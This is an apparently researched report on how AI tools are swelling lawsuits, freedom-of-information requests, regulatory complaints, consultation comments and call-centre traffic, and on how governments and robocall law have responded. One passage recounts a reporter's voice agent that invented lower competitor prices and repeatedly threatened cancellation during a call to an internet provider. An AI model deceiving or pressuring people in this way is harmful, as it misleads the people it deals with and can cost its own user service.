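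Calibrating a detector requires documents whose origin is known. Filings from before ChatGPT can serve as the human examples. For the AI examples, the Stanford researchers used filings in which judges had found invented citations, nearly 1,000 of them according to Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026). These filings come from a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris. By April 2026 the database held more than 1,200 cases, about 800 of them from American courts, according to OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026).

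Calibration helps because it adjusts the raw percentage flagged to account for the detector's errors. In a simple case, suppose that at one setting a detector flags 5% of the human examples, 65% of the AI examples and 29% of new complaints. If a share s of the new complaints is AI-written, then 0.05 + 0.60s = 0.29, so s is 40%. A stricter setting might flag 1% of the human examples, 31% of the AI examples and 13% of new complaints. Then 0.01 + 0.30s = 0.13, so s is still 40%, even though the raw percentage has fallen by more than half.

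Stanford's method estimates how many filings resemble those with invented citations more than those from before ChatGPT. By this measure, the share of Santa Clara complaints examined rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports that San Francisco also exceeded a third, and that these figures exclude debt-collection cases. Focal News reports that the share among self-represented people in Santa Clara rose from 19% in 2024 to 72% in 2026, and that about a third of lawyers' complaints also showed signs of AI.

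The method is biased towards catching people who didn't check their drafts, because they are the ones who file invented citations. People who edit carefully leave fewer traces, and Stanford HAI calls its estimates conservative. The federal figure may also be too low, because Shah and Levy measured how often their detector flagged human writing in legal complaints, but not how often it missed AI writing in them. If it caught only half, the true figure for early 2026 would be about 36% instead of 18%.

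These percentages don't measure additional lawsuits, because many of the people in Santa Clara who drafted with AI would have sued anyway. Dan Ho, a Stanford law professor who worked on the study, told Focal News that many self-represented people use AI instead of searching the internet or going to the library, and that it could improve their complaints.

### What else could explain the rise?

Shah and Levy call their study descriptive and say they do not identify a causal effect. Everyone got access to ChatGPT at the same time, so they have no courts without it to study and can only compare the present with the past. They say the pattern is hard to explain without AI, but they are less careful in their conclusion, where they call the increase "technology-driven".

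Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that the original paper goes further than its data allow, because the rise in the self-represented share began in 2021, well before ChatGPT. This is true in one of the paper's two data series, but it matters less than it seems because the early rise only reversed a fall during the pandemic. The share fell from 14.1% in 2019 to 12.5% in 2021 and was back at 14.1% in 2022. It then rose to 14.9% in 2023, 17.1% in 2024 and 19.9% in 2025. Cohen-Sasson also adjusted for the pandemic, and his estimate of the acceleration hardly changed.

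The reply's economic argument is that American household debt reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, and that people who fall behind on their debts get sued and can't afford lawyers. But this would increase the number of self-represented defendants, which fell in federal courts. A dispute over a $2,000 credit card bill also wouldn't normally reach a federal court, which hears cases under federal law or disputes between people from different states over more than $75,000.

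The argument would be stronger if it were about debtors who sue, for example over a collector's conduct or a foreclosure. Georgetown Law rightly notes that poorer people tend to bring the "simple" cases, so hardship could explain the growth in these cases as well as AI could. The fall in fee waivers is evidence against hardship as the cause, although many people with heavy debts earn too much to qualify for a waiver.

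The two sides also disagree about whether the 2008 recession raised the self-represented share. Georgetown Law reads Shah and Levy's data as showing a rise from 10% to 14% between 2008 and 2012, which would mean that a recession can raise the share by several points. Shah and Levy describe the share as stable, using the series that stays near 11%. Comparing regions with different levels of economic distress could test whether a recession has this effect, but neither federal study did so.

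Weaker federal enforcement is a more serious rival explanation for 2025. Georgetown Law notes that by October of that year, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had dropped or rolled back 42 enforcement actions, and the Justice Department's civil rights division had frozen new litigation and then lost most of its lawyers. People who could once have relied on an agency might now have to sue for themselves. The timing fits, since the largest annual increase came in 2025 and the extra docket entries within each case appeared only that year.

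Enforcement can't explain the rise before January 2025, when the new administration took office. By then the share had already gone from 11.4% to 14.5%, more than half of its total rise. But more than half of the increase in the number of cases over the old average came in fiscal year 2025. Enforcement could therefore account for much of the recent growth without being the original cause.

The reply cites research showing that detectors wrongly flag writing by people who are not native English speakers and can miss AI text that has been paraphrased. False flags would inflate the estimates, but with one false alarm in 800 older complaints, they can't have inflated them much, unless self-represented people write very differently from the lawyers who dominate the sample. Missed AI text would make the estimates too low. Georgetown Law also wrongly describes all 1,600 complaints as self-represented.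 Its broader worry about using a detector on text it was not tested on is sound, and Stanford's range of 10% to 98% supports it, but Stanford still found a steep rise after calibration.

Together, the studies show that many more people are suing in federal court without lawyers and that AI writing in complaints has become common. AI probably caused some of the increase, since the growth is among plaintiffs, in cases where drafting is much of the work, and in nearly every state, but the studies cannot show how much. Researchers could investigate this by linking each complaint to a survey asking the person who filed it whether they used AI and whether they would have sued without it.

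### Companies file in bulk too

The reply objects to treating self-represented people as the source of the strain when companies file debt claims in large numbers, often hoping to win because the debtor never responds. The federal studies provide little evidence on this because most such claims go to state courts, and the headline Stanford figures exclude debt cases. The best estimates of AI use therefore omit the largest group of bulk filers. This group is big, and Pew's *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (2026) describes courts that have turned to AI to help check the paperwork.

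Civil filings in state courts rose from 11.3 million in 2022 to 12.5 million in 2023, mainly because of contract disputes, according to Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts*. A researcher at the National Center for State Courts told Law360 that administrators don't know whether AI is the reason. It seems too early for AI to have caused most of the increase, since only 1% of the sampled federal complaints showed signs of AI text in 2023. Debt claims are contract disputes, so ordinary bulk filing of those claims is at least as likely an explanation.

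A chatbot may help a debtor answer a claim they would otherwise lose by default, while a debt collector can use the same software to prepare thousands of claims that nobody examines closely. A court that counted only its AI-assisted filings would treat these as the same problem, even though the debtor's answer gives the judge something to decide and the collector is relying on debtors not to answer.

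### Very long submissions and very frequent filers

The caseload of German social courts, which hear disputes about pensions, health insurance and unemployment benefits, has risen by 55% in a year. Some submissions run to more than 4,000 pages. At two minutes a page, reading one of these would take a judge more than three working weeks. As in the queueing examples, a few such files can delay everyone else even if most submissions are short.

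The caseload figure alone doesn't show that AI is responsible. A change in benefit rules, or a benefits office that starts refusing more claims, would also send people to these courts. The page counts fit qualitative flooding more closely, though medical records and old correspondence can also make a file long. German social courts generally charge benefit claimants no court fees, so the effort of preparing a case played a larger part in limiting the number of cases there than in American federal courts.

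Courts can also restrict what individual litigants may file, as judges in Florida and British Columbia have recently done. These orders typically require someone with a record of meritless cases to get a judge's permission before starting another. They don't affect anyone else's access, and they suit a court where one person with a chatbot files as much as dozens of others. But a judge has to review the person's record before making the order, and then read their requests for permission.

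Such orders would do little to slow the growth in filings in American federal courts, because most of it seems to come from people with no record of filing. In Cohen-Sasson's sample, 79% of the complaints that looked AI-written came from plaintiffs whose names had not appeared before, compared with 70% of the others. A preliminary analysis by Shah and Levy, based only on surnames, suggests that existing filers have also become more active, but that new filers account for much more of the growth.

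## What is happening to regulators and public services?

Most public bodies publish much less about their caseloads than American federal courts do, so there is less evidence about them. Schmitz and colleagues did the widest survey. They searched for signs of agentic flooding in 12 countries, including Australia, Brazil, Germany and Japan, and covered 13 areas of government in each, such as benefits, tax, immigration and public consultations.

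Language models did most of the searching. For each country and area, a model with web access listed services that AI might be flooding, which gave 2,288 candidates. After a quick human check, one model looked for evidence about each service and another criticised the result, for up to five rounds. A human reviewer made the final decision, which left 84 cases in 11 countries. The models cost about $200 to run.

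A case had to pass three tests. First, there had to be a specific, plausible way for AI to make the request easier. Second, there had to be evidence that demand had changed as expected. Third, the government or a reputable outside source, such as a news outlet or a legal journal, had to have publicly attributed the change to AI. The third test ruled out the most candidates.

Officials blamed AI in 58 of the 84 cases (69%), and only outside sources did so in the other 26. In 87% of cases, AI made it easy to produce text that sounds legally competent, which people usually submitted by hand. Requests became longer or more complex in 76 cases (90%) and more numerous in 50 (60%). Both happened in 42 cases, which leaves only eight where requests became more numerous but not longer or more complex.

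Courts and legal services account for 19 cases, complaints to regulators for ten and benefits for nine. Most cases involve ordinary people acting in good faith. But in Brazil, some people tried to get disability benefits with AI-generated medical certificates, and in the United States, organised campaigns challenged voter registrations in bulk.

### What the survey can't show

Dividing 84 by 2,288, which gives about 4%, is not a reliable way to estimate the share of public services that AI is flooding. The model picked candidates because they looked likely to be affected, which raises the share, but a service dropped out if nobody had publicly mentioned AI, which lowers it. Countries also differ in how openly officials discuss their workload, and the researchers wrote all their prompts in English.

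The survey can't show that AI caused the surges either. Only 25 of the 84 cases come with figures for several years, and some of those figures start rising before ChatGPT's release. For the rest, the evidence of AI's role is mainly the word of someone in a position to know. Schmitz and colleagues argue that if AI weren't the cause, many officials in different countries and services would have had to make the same mistake independently. That is a fair point, but officials read the same news, so their mistakes may not be independent, and one who wants a bigger budget or a new fee has a reason to blame AI. Australia, the survey's first example, shows how relying on officials' explanations can mislead.

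### Freedom-of-information requests in Australia

Australians can ask federal agencies for documents, including their own immigration or welfare files. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) oversees the system, and its *Annual report 2024–25 Volume 2* (2025) gives the number of requests for seven years.

| Year to June | Requests | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 38,879 | +13% |
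| 2020 | 41,333 | +6% |
| 2021 | 34,797 | −16% |
| 2022 | 34,236 | −2% |
| 2023 | 34,219 | almost none |
| 2024 | 34,706 | +1% |
| 2025 | 43,456 | +25% |

For a year and a half after ChatGPT's release, requests hardly grew. The 2025 figure is a record, but it is only 5% above the 2020 figure, which predates ChatGPT. The Department of Home Affairs, which handles immigration, accounts for 62% of the latest increase. Almost all of its requests were for personal information, and it chose not to explain the rise. Other agencies gave various reasons. The national broadcaster, for example, had far more requests from journalists. The Freedom of Information Commissioner at the time, Toni Pirani, concluded that there didn't seem to be a single cause.

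The extra requests led to a longer queue. Agencies made 18% more decisions than the year before, but unfinished requests still rose from about 7,300 to 11,400. The evidence that the average request became harder to handle is weaker. Agencies reported spending 3.6 staff days per request received, down from 4.2. Part of that fall comes from requests they hadn't finished yet, but staff time per finished request also fell, from roughly 4.4 days to 4.0. The federal police reported larger and more complex requests, so requests may have become harder to handle at some agencies despite the lower average.

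Officials are nevertheless seeing AI-written requests. Parliament of Australia's *Key issues*, a Senate committee's account of the evidence on a bill to change the system, quotes an official from the Attorney-General's Department who said agencies had described requests that were long and hard to understand. She said staff sometimes had to ask applicants several times what they wanted. But agencies have no legal duty to record which requests AI may have written.

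The best available estimate comes from Services Australia, which runs welfare payments. According to Predavec (2025), in *Are Freedom of Information requests truly out of control*, the agency thought that AI had generated 20% of its pending freedom of information requests for personal information and up to half of the others. It received only 236 requests for non-personal information in 2024–25, down from 281 the year before, and its total rose by just 8%. If the estimates are right, most people using AI were probably writing requests they would have made anyway. Predavec, a critic of the bill who was writing for a think tank's website, adds that AI detectors may wrongly flag such formulaic requests.

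### A flood that AI didn't cause

Ministers defending the bill relied heavily on what had happened to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. The requests it received rose by 2,288% in 2023–24, from about 24 to 573. One minister said the government was sure that AI bots had generated many of the anonymous requests it was getting. The Attorney-General said in a speech that nearly 600 requests from an "automated generator" had taken a whole team away from its work for more than three months.

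Startup Daily's *Why Albanese government claims that AI is behind a surge* (2025) traced the requests to real people using an online form. The Free Speech Union of Australia had set up the form so people could ask what information eSafety held about their social media accounts. Its co-founder, Reuben Kirkham, described the form as "more or less 1990s technology" with no AI in it. eSafety blamed a campaign to divert its resources, which participants had acknowledged on social media.

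Ministers and critics disagree about how much harm this did. Predavec points out that most of the 2023–24 requests were later withdrawn, and that eSafety made 99% of its decisions on time the following year. The requests could still have disrupted the agency for three months, because an agency used to two requests a month would have had few people trained to handle them. Either way, a simple web form was enough to overwhelm a small office's usual routine, and ministers attributed the result to AI. A survey that relies on official attribution will include some cases like this.

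Australia's *Freedom of Information Amendment Bill 2025* would have banned anonymous requests, introduced application fees and let agencies refuse requests that needed more than 40 hours of work. It never passed, and the Parliament of Australia (2025) lists it as "Not Proceeding". In their survey, Schmitz and colleagues at one point count the return of Australian fees among the responses that appear to be effective, but elsewhere they correctly say that the government had only considered it.

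### Appeals in Scotland

There is stronger evidence of AI's effect on appeals in Scotland. The Scottish Information Commissioner's *Commissioner warns of FOI risk following 83% rise in appeals*, published in September 2026, reports that public bodies received 111,241 information requests in 2025–26, up 13%, while appeals to the Commissioner rose from 593 to 1,084. His office found that 34% of appeals in one three-month period were machine-generated, and it also saw more people using AI to file several appeals each.

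If the rate of appeals per request had stayed the same as the year before, the extra requests would have brought the total to only about 670 appeals. Most of the increase therefore comes from more appeals per request, as one would expect if AI makes it easier to challenge a refusal. If 34% of appeals had been machine-generated all year, there would have been about 370 of them, equal to three-quarters of the increase. This probably overstates AI's effect, since the three months behind the 34% figure may have been unusual and some of those people would have appealed anyway. The Commissioner, David Hamilton, also mentions high-profile cases that made more people aware of their rights.

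Hamilton says the rise is putting an "unsustainable strain" on his small team. It closed 891 appeals, 14% more than the year before, but still fell behind by nearly 200. Many appeals were justified, since 77% of the 301 that ended in a formal decision went at least partly in the requester's favour. That figure includes appeals written without AI, so the rate for AI-written ones could be higher or lower.

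The ICO, the information regulator for the rest of the United Kingdom, is more cautious. Its guidance for public bodies, *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), suggests only that AI "may explain" why many of them received more requests in 2025. Staff at these bodies told the ICO that AI-assisted requests can be long and repetitive, and often ask for more than the person wants. If the requester also uses AI to answer follow-up questions, each reply can be another long email. A request written by AI is still valid, even if it cites rulings that don't exist. But officials can refuse a request that would take too much work or is part of a campaign to disrupt them.

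An appeals body's average completion time can also fall while its queue grows. In an account of its own casework, Australia's OAIC (2026) reports that it received 46% more applications to review agencies' decisions in the nine months to March 2026 than a year earlier. Its average time to finish a review fell from 13.5 months to 7.2, but the earlier average was unusually high because the office had been clearing old cases. It received 2,206 applications and finished 1,811. The OAIC attributes the growth in applications to greater public awareness and more complex technology, and does not name AI.

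### Tax valuations, benefits and complaints

Dutch municipalities value homes for tax purposes, and owners can object. Schmitz and colleagues list these objections among their more severe cases. TNO reports that municipalities are receiving more objections, though it gives no numbers. It describes a recent court case in which a municipality and the court spent a lot of time refuting arguments based on sources that ChatGPT had probably invented.

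Even a precise count of Dutch objections would be hard to interpret. Firms also file them for homeowners, and the government recently stopped those firms from collecting fees on certain types of objection. If the firms now file fewer objections and individuals with chatbots file more, the total could stay flat. A municipality would have to count the two groups separately to see the change.

The available figure for British benefits is weaker still. Loosemore writes in Computer Weekly that benefit appeals have risen by more than 60% since 2022, when the first AI tools for benefit claimants appeared. However, appeals also rise when more people apply or officials refuse more claims. He doesn't give the number of appeals per refused claim, which would be a better measure.

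Complaints about financial firms have grown even faster. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an American regulator, received about 3.2 million complaints in 2024 and 6.6 million in 2025, according to Orrick's *CFPB reports complaint volume doubled in 2025* (2026). About 88% of the 2025 complaints concerned credit reports. The bureau describes its system as "overwhelmed by fictitious claims", according to WTOP's *Should you even bother making a complaint to the CFPB* (2026). AI did not necessarily write these claims, since companies that send the same template for thousands of customers could produce a similar rise.

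Much of the extra work falls on businesses, because the bureau forwarded 5.9 million of these complaints to companies for a response. The bureau has also proposed making its complaints team 40% smaller than it was at the start of 2025. If complaints now take longer, it will be hard to separate the effect of the cuts from that of the extra volume. In Britain, TNO reports, again without giving figures, that AI-drafted complaints have increased sharply at the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms.

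### When officials count comments

A flood of comments in a public consultation can mislead officials as well as delay them, because they may read the number of comments as a sign of public opinion. Such floods occurred long before chatbots were common. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecoms regulator, received more than 22 million comments on repealing net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic over other traffic.

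New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of these comments were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had submitted about 8.5 million in favour of repeal, using the names of real people who mostly hadn't agreed to it. One college student who opposed repeal had used software to submit more than 7.7 million comments under invented names. With so many fakes on both sides, the regulator could learn almost nothing about public opinion from the totals.

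Language models make mass letter-writing campaigns harder to process. When 10,000 people send the same form letter, an official can read it once and record how many people signed. If AI writes 10,000 different letters making the same point, someone has to read them all or trust software to group them correctly.

RadicalxChange's *Building the canals before the flood* describes the recent case of a go-kart track that was about to lose its lease because of competing demands for the car park it uses. The operators appealed for help on social media, and their supporters used AI to send the council 3,682 submissions, nearly all in favour of the track. The operators boasted that the submissions came to 345,000 words and would take staff 45 days to read.

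That is about 94 words each, and a person reading at a normal speed would finish them all in around 24 hours. Forty-five days would be plausible if an official spent about six minutes logging, checking and summarising each submission. The workload therefore depends mostly on the number of submissions, and shorter ones would barely reduce it. The supporters were presumably real, and their number shows that the track had many fans. It doesn't show how they compare with people who would rather have the parking spaces and didn't organise a campaign.

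The survey includes similar cases in national government. During a consultation on Japan's energy plan, the authorities blocked submissions from certain internet addresses. Officials there, and in German consultations on environmental impact, also dismissed responses in batches. Batch dismissal saves time, but officials can miss an objection that raises a new fact if it resembles the others in its batch. The Parliament of Australia committee heard about Washington State, which lets agencies refuse information requests that they believe a bot generated. The state changed its law after election workers received a flood of requests around the 2020 election. ChatGPT had not yet been released, so simpler software must have been enough to generate those requests.

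### Which services are most exposed?

Schmitz and colleagues list 13 factors that may predict how likely AI is to flood a service and how much harm this would do. Five concern likelihood: what agents can do, who has access to them, how easily they can use the service's website or forms, how much effort a request takes, and how much a successful one is worth. Four concern how well the service can absorb a surge, for instance because it uses standard data formats. The last four are rigid budget rules, legal duties to process every request, budgets that assume many people won't claim, and the cost of each successful request.

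They don't place their 84 cases in this matrix. The following table illustrates how it might work for two of them. The ratings are rough judgements based on the evidence above.

| Factors | Dutch valuation objections | Australian information requests |
|---|---|---|
| What agents can do, and who has them | High risk: free chatbots can draft the argument | High risk: free chatbots can draft the request |
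| Ease of submitting | High risk: free text is accepted | High risk: no set form or proof of identity |
| Effort a request takes without AI | High risk: the owner needs comparisons and an argument | Lower risk: a short letter is enough |
| Value of success | High risk: a lower tax bill | Lower risk: usually no money |
| Ability to absorb a surge | Unclear without figures on delay | High risk: the backlog has grown by more than half |
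| Budget rules and duty to respond | High risk: each objection needs a decision | High risk: the law sets a deadline |
| Assumed take-up and cost of each success | High risk: the municipality loses revenue | Lower risk: most of the cost is staff time |

The two services differ most in how much effort a claim takes and how much it is worth, the factors Schmitz and colleagues emphasise. They expect the highest near-term risk where claims are worth a lot of money but have been too difficult for many people to make. They suggest tax authorities and courts as examples, and the German social courts fit this pattern.

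AI agents could increase claims most where the effort of claiming has deterred the largest share of people. Suppose 10,000 people could make a claim. If the effort deters 95% of them, the office receives 500 claims, and demand could grow twentyfold. If 80% already claim, demand can grow by a quarter at most. The value of the claim determines how many of the remaining people will bother to ask an agent, and how much the office will have to pay out when they succeed.

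This reasoning works best where each person can make only one claim. An owner can object to each valuation only once, but one person can send fifty information requests. That may be why information regulators are already reporting strain even though their service ranks lower on effort and value. Nobody has tested whether the 13 factors predict which services AI will flood, and the matrix doesn't assign them weights.

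### How governments have responded

Schmitz and colleagues found that governments had explicitly responded to AI-driven demand in 56% of the cases, usually with a small measure such as guidance on using AI. They also counted three kinds of more active response.

| Response | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Giving officials AI tools | 21 (25%) | Software to detect fake medical certificates in Brazil |
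| Adding friction | 14 (17%) | Blocking internet addresses in Japan |
| Redesigning the service | 13 (15%) | A service for checking case numbers in South Korea |

All the redesigns were minor, and most of the AI tools handled one step of a process while people did the rest. Schmitz and colleagues expect governments to rely more on friction, such as fees or caps, if demand surges, because it can be introduced within weeks, while rebuilding a service takes years. They think friction would probably keep services running, although it would also keep out some people with good claims.

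The survey describes the strain so far as moderate. It found overworked staff, requests for more money and calls to loosen legal duties to respond, but less disruption than past mass comment campaigns caused. This still seems right for large departments, but less so for small appeals bodies such as Scotland's, where a few hundred extra cases amount to most of a year's work. The survey's volume figures also stop in 2025, and OAIC (2026) announced in October that demand in Australia had continued to grow.

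## What happens to call centres, and what did robocall rules achieve?

A customer who wants a lower internet bill usually has to phone and argue for it, and many people never do. In Business Insider's *I made a voice agent to call my internet provider* (2025), a reporter gave this job to an AI agent. It took about an hour to clone the reporter's voice from a radio interview and load the account details. On the phone, the agent complained, invented lower prices at rival companies and repeatedly threatened to cancel. When the representative refused to lower the bill, it asked for a transfer to someone who would. The reporter stopped it after about five minutes, fearing that it would get the internet disconnected.

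The agent didn't get a discount, but it would have stayed on the line indefinitely. The provider lost only five minutes of a representative's time because the reporter stepped in. The hour of preparation would have deterred most customers, but newer products don't require it.

Invoca (2025), whose software tracks businesses' phone calls, has published the most specific figures on how common such calls are. Since July 2025, Google has let people ask an AI agent to phone several local businesses, such as plumbers, vets and hair salons, for prices and appointment times. Invoca found that the agent's pricing calls rose 162% from September to October and 324% from October to November. November's total was about eleven times September's, but still less than 1% of all calls to the kinds of business the agent can phone. Growth from such a small base is a poor guide to the future. At November's growth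 rate, calls equal to 1% of the businesses' existing call volume would grow to three-quarters of it within three months.

Businesses left 26% of these calls unanswered and gave no price in 48% of the calls they did answer, so only about 38 calls in 100 produced a quote. Invoca doesn't give the same figures for human callers, so it's unclear whether businesses were avoiding the agent or are bad at answering the phone in general. Plumbers and pest controllers often said they couldn't quote without a home visit. If an agent phones five plumbers and its user hires one, the other four have taken a call that brought them no work, whereas a user making the calls themselves might have stopped after two.

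Most claims of a larger surge come from companies that sell protection against it. Business Insider quotes executives from Reality Defender and ValidSoft, which make deepfake detectors, and from IBM, which has invested in Reality Defender. They describe rising call volumes but give no numbers. Contact Center Pipeline's *Are You Ready for Bots to Call?*, by a consultant, predicts that agents will contact ten companies at once and follow up with each every hour, but it also gives no call data. No regulator or phone company seems to have published an independent count. Google and Meta could settle the question, because they know how many calls their agents make and how long each one lasts.

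### How well do the agents of late 2026 handle calls?

Personal agents that make phone calls became widely available in the autumn of 2026. Meta's Muse, which launched in the United States in September, can now phone American businesses for subscribers who pay at least $20 a month. *Meta brings Pixel-like Call for Me features to Muse for $20/month* (Keverenge, 2026) compares the calling feature with similar ones in Google's Gemini, Grok Bot and Instinct, a start-up's product. *Muse тепер може здійснювати дзвінки до компаній США* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Muse has more than ten million users. Meta suggests using it for calls people would rather not make, such as those to cable companies or the DMV, the state offices that issue driving licences, so public bodies can expect these calls too.

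Some users still have a reason to avoid long holds, because long Grok Bot calls use up part of a subscriber's weekly allowance, according to PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* (2026). But Steele (2026) reported in *Gemini can now handle task requests for free* that on 17 November, Google made Gemini's Tasks feature free in six countries and added calls to businesses. Unless Google limits the length of these calls, its users have no reason to care how long they take.

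The evidence on how well these agents perform is anecdotal. A Meta researcher wrote that Muse got through a phone menu, waited on hold and resolved a problem with a human representative. In CBS News' *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks*, a user of an agent called Fo says it saved her several calls and about 40 minutes when she needed an appointment with her electric company.

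But software may not have made that call. The head of Wajo, the company behind Fo, says it uses people to handle phone calls (Сизов, 2026, *Людей дратує коли їм дзвонить ШІ агент, частина компаній повертає людей-операторів*). Other start-ups there also pass difficult tasks to human contractors. Meta has tested the same approach. *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans* (Koebler, 2026) quotes an internal announcement that Muse could now hand requests to "a trained human agent". One tester learned only after the call that a person had made it. Meta told Reuters that it would release the option only with proper disclosures (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta is testing human callers behind its Muse AI agent, Reuters reports*). Stanciuc adds that an earlier Facebook assistant, M, never automated more than about 30% of its work before the company closed it in 2018.

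The wages of human callers will limit the number of difficult calls until the software can handle them alone. If a contractor costs $15 an hour, 40 minutes on hold costs $10, and no company would pay for fifty such calls to pursue one small refund.

Businesses can also refuse to talk to agents. Many hang up on AI callers, according to a TechCrunch report summarised in *What Muse's paid-only AI phone calls mean for you* (Owen, 2026). *AI agents complicate restaurant booking operations* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that British restaurants are struggling with automated booking requests. *AI Booking Bots Are Flooding UK Restaurants* (Faisal, 2026) describes how Dave Strauss, co-owner of the London restaurant Bouchon Racine, asked one suspiciously smooth caller whether it was a bot. It said yes, and he told it never to call again. Faisal links the problem to Muse, but Muse phones only American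 businesses, so this was probably another product. Hanging up takes seconds, but staff first have to recognise that the caller is an AI, and the internet provider's representative showed no sign of doing so.

### What waiting on hold used to do

A long hold reduces demand because some people don't call and others give up waiting. *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports a poll in which more than half of 1,001 American adults said they would give an automated system only three minutes. Parloa, which sells customer service AI, commissioned the poll, and people may be more patient than they say. Even so, call centres depend on some callers hanging up, which AI agents don't have to do.

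Suppose 100 people an hour call a centre that can answer 80. The wait grows until 20 of them, or one in five, hang up. If AI agents that never hang up make 50 of the 100 calls, all 20 abandoned calls must come from the 50 human callers, two in five of whom give up. If AI agents make 80 of the calls, people can hardly get through. In each case the centre records 80 answered calls and 20 abandoned ones, so the number of abandoned calls doesn't reveal the change, and the average wait may not either.

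Many companies offer to call customers back instead of keeping them on hold. This saves time for a person, but when an AI agent is calling, the main benefit is that the company frees a phone line. A call-back can also restore a little of the effort of calling if the company uses the number on the customer's account instead of the one the agent called from. The customer then has to pick up, and some won't bother if the agent's request was unlikely to succeed.

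This would be hard on people who use an agent because they can't manage phone calls. British equality law requires services to make reasonable adjustments for disabled people, and Loosemore (2026), in *AI Agents Hit The Phones*, suggests it would be hard to deny that letting an agent call is one. He also worries that people without a disability will use this argument to get their agents through. He thinks most services have a few years to prepare before such agents become mainstream.

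A California law that takes effect in January 2027 sets a 15-minute limit for companies whose revenue exceeds $500 million. Within that time, they must put the customer through to a human or arrange to phone back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). Each violation can bring a fine of up to $5,000. Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026) adds that the company can schedule the conversation within one business day. The law will help people who are stuck with a chatbot. But if companies must treat an AI agent's request like the customer's own, every agent can ask for a person immediately, and chatbots will no longer keep those requests from reaching staff.

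Identity checks are currently a bigger obstacle for AI agents than waiting on hold. Chen (2026), in *Pixel 11 Owners Get Gemini Business Calling*, reports that Gemini's calling feature can't make payments or share health information, so the user has to take over. In *Companies use AI to take your calls*, the developer of a calling agent named Piper reports about 50 successful calls and says the main failures came when companies wanted complex verification or documents. In 2024, a journalist's voice clone gave 123456789 when a call centre asked for an account number (Radiolab, 2024).

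These checks will get weaker as users give agents more information. Business Insider's reporter supplied the account details in advance, and asking for an account number can't stop an agent that already has it. Texting a code to the customer's phone works better, because the customer has to read it out or type it in. However, an agent with access to its user's messages could find the code itself, and Muse can already read a user's email with permission.

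If a company's own AI answers the phone, a persistent AI caller takes up computing time instead of a representative's time. The company can let the call go on indefinitely, provided its AI has a fixed limit on discounts and doesn't transfer callers just because they insist. The California law will make it hard to refuse those transfers. Many companies don't yet have AI that can handle these calls anyway. In a Gartner survey cited by Business Insider, 85% of customer-support leaders were using AI chatbots or interested in them, but only 11% said the investment had mostly or fully met their expectations.

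### How American law tackled robocalls

Automated calls became a political issue in the United States long before AI agents existed. When Congress passed the Telephone Consumer Protection Act in 1991, it found that more than 300,000 salespeople were calling over 18 million Americans a day. Machines that dialled numbers in sequence were also tying up emergency lines. The Act bans the use of an autodialler or an artificial or recorded voice to call mobile phones, unless the recipient has agreed or there is an emergency. It also restricts artificial and recorded voices in calls to homes. Recipients can sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly.

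The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, opened the Do Not Call registry in 2003. Telemarketers must stop calling the home and mobile numbers that people list there, and this includes calls made by human salespeople. The registry seemed to work at first. In a Harris poll early in 2004, 92% of people who had signed up said they were getting fewer sales calls. But the registry affects only callers who obey it, and internet calling then made it very cheap to call from abroad and display a false number, which is known as spoofing. By 2017 the FTC was getting about seven million complaints a year.

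In 2019 Congress passed the TRACED Act, which requires phone companies to use a system called STIR/SHAKEN to authenticate caller IDs. Large companies had to adopt it by mid-2021, and most small ones by mid-2023. It works as follows:

1. The caller's phone company grades the call. An A means it knows the customer and knows that they may use the number. A B means it knows the customer but hasn't confirmed the number, and a C means it knows only where the call entered its network.
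2. It puts the grade, both phone numbers and the time into a short digital message, and signs this with a secret key.
3. The signed message travels with the call from one network to the next.
4. The recipient's phone company uses a public certificate to check who signed the message and whether anyone has altered it.
5. It combines the result with other information about the number to decide whether to connect the call, label it as likely spam or block it.

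An A grade doesn't mean the caller is honest, because a scammer can rent a real number. Calls also lose their signatures when they pass through older equipment that doesn't use internet technology. In 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed rules to close this gap.

Investigators can trace a call without a signature. The Industry Traceback Group, run by a trade association of phone companies, asks the recipient's phone company which company passed it the suspicious call, then asks that company the same question, and so on until it reaches the one that let the caller onto the network. The FCC can order other phone companies to refuse that company's traffic. It did this in 2022 with companies carrying a huge campaign of fake car-warranty calls, and later reported that such calls had fallen by 99%.

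In January 2024, a cloned voice of President Biden told New Hampshire voters not to vote in the state's primary. The following month, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the 1991 Act, so calls that use them require the same consent as recorded calls.

### Did the number of calls fall?

No comparable count goes back to 1991, so the effect of the original Act is unknown. The most widely quoted robocall figures come from YouMail, which makes a call-blocking app and estimates the national total from calls to its users.

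| Year | US robocalls (billions) | What happened that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 47.8 | – |
| 2019 | 58.5 | Congress passed the TRACED Act in December |
| 2020 | 45.9 | The pandemic closed many call centres |
| 2021 | 50.5 | Large phone companies had to authenticate calls |
| 2022 | 50.3 | The FCC acted against car-warranty calls |
| 2023 | 55.0 | Most small phone companies had to authenticate calls |
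| 2024 | 52.8 | The FCC ruled on AI voices |
| 2025 | 52.5 | The FCC barred over 1,200 phone companies from passing calls to other networks |

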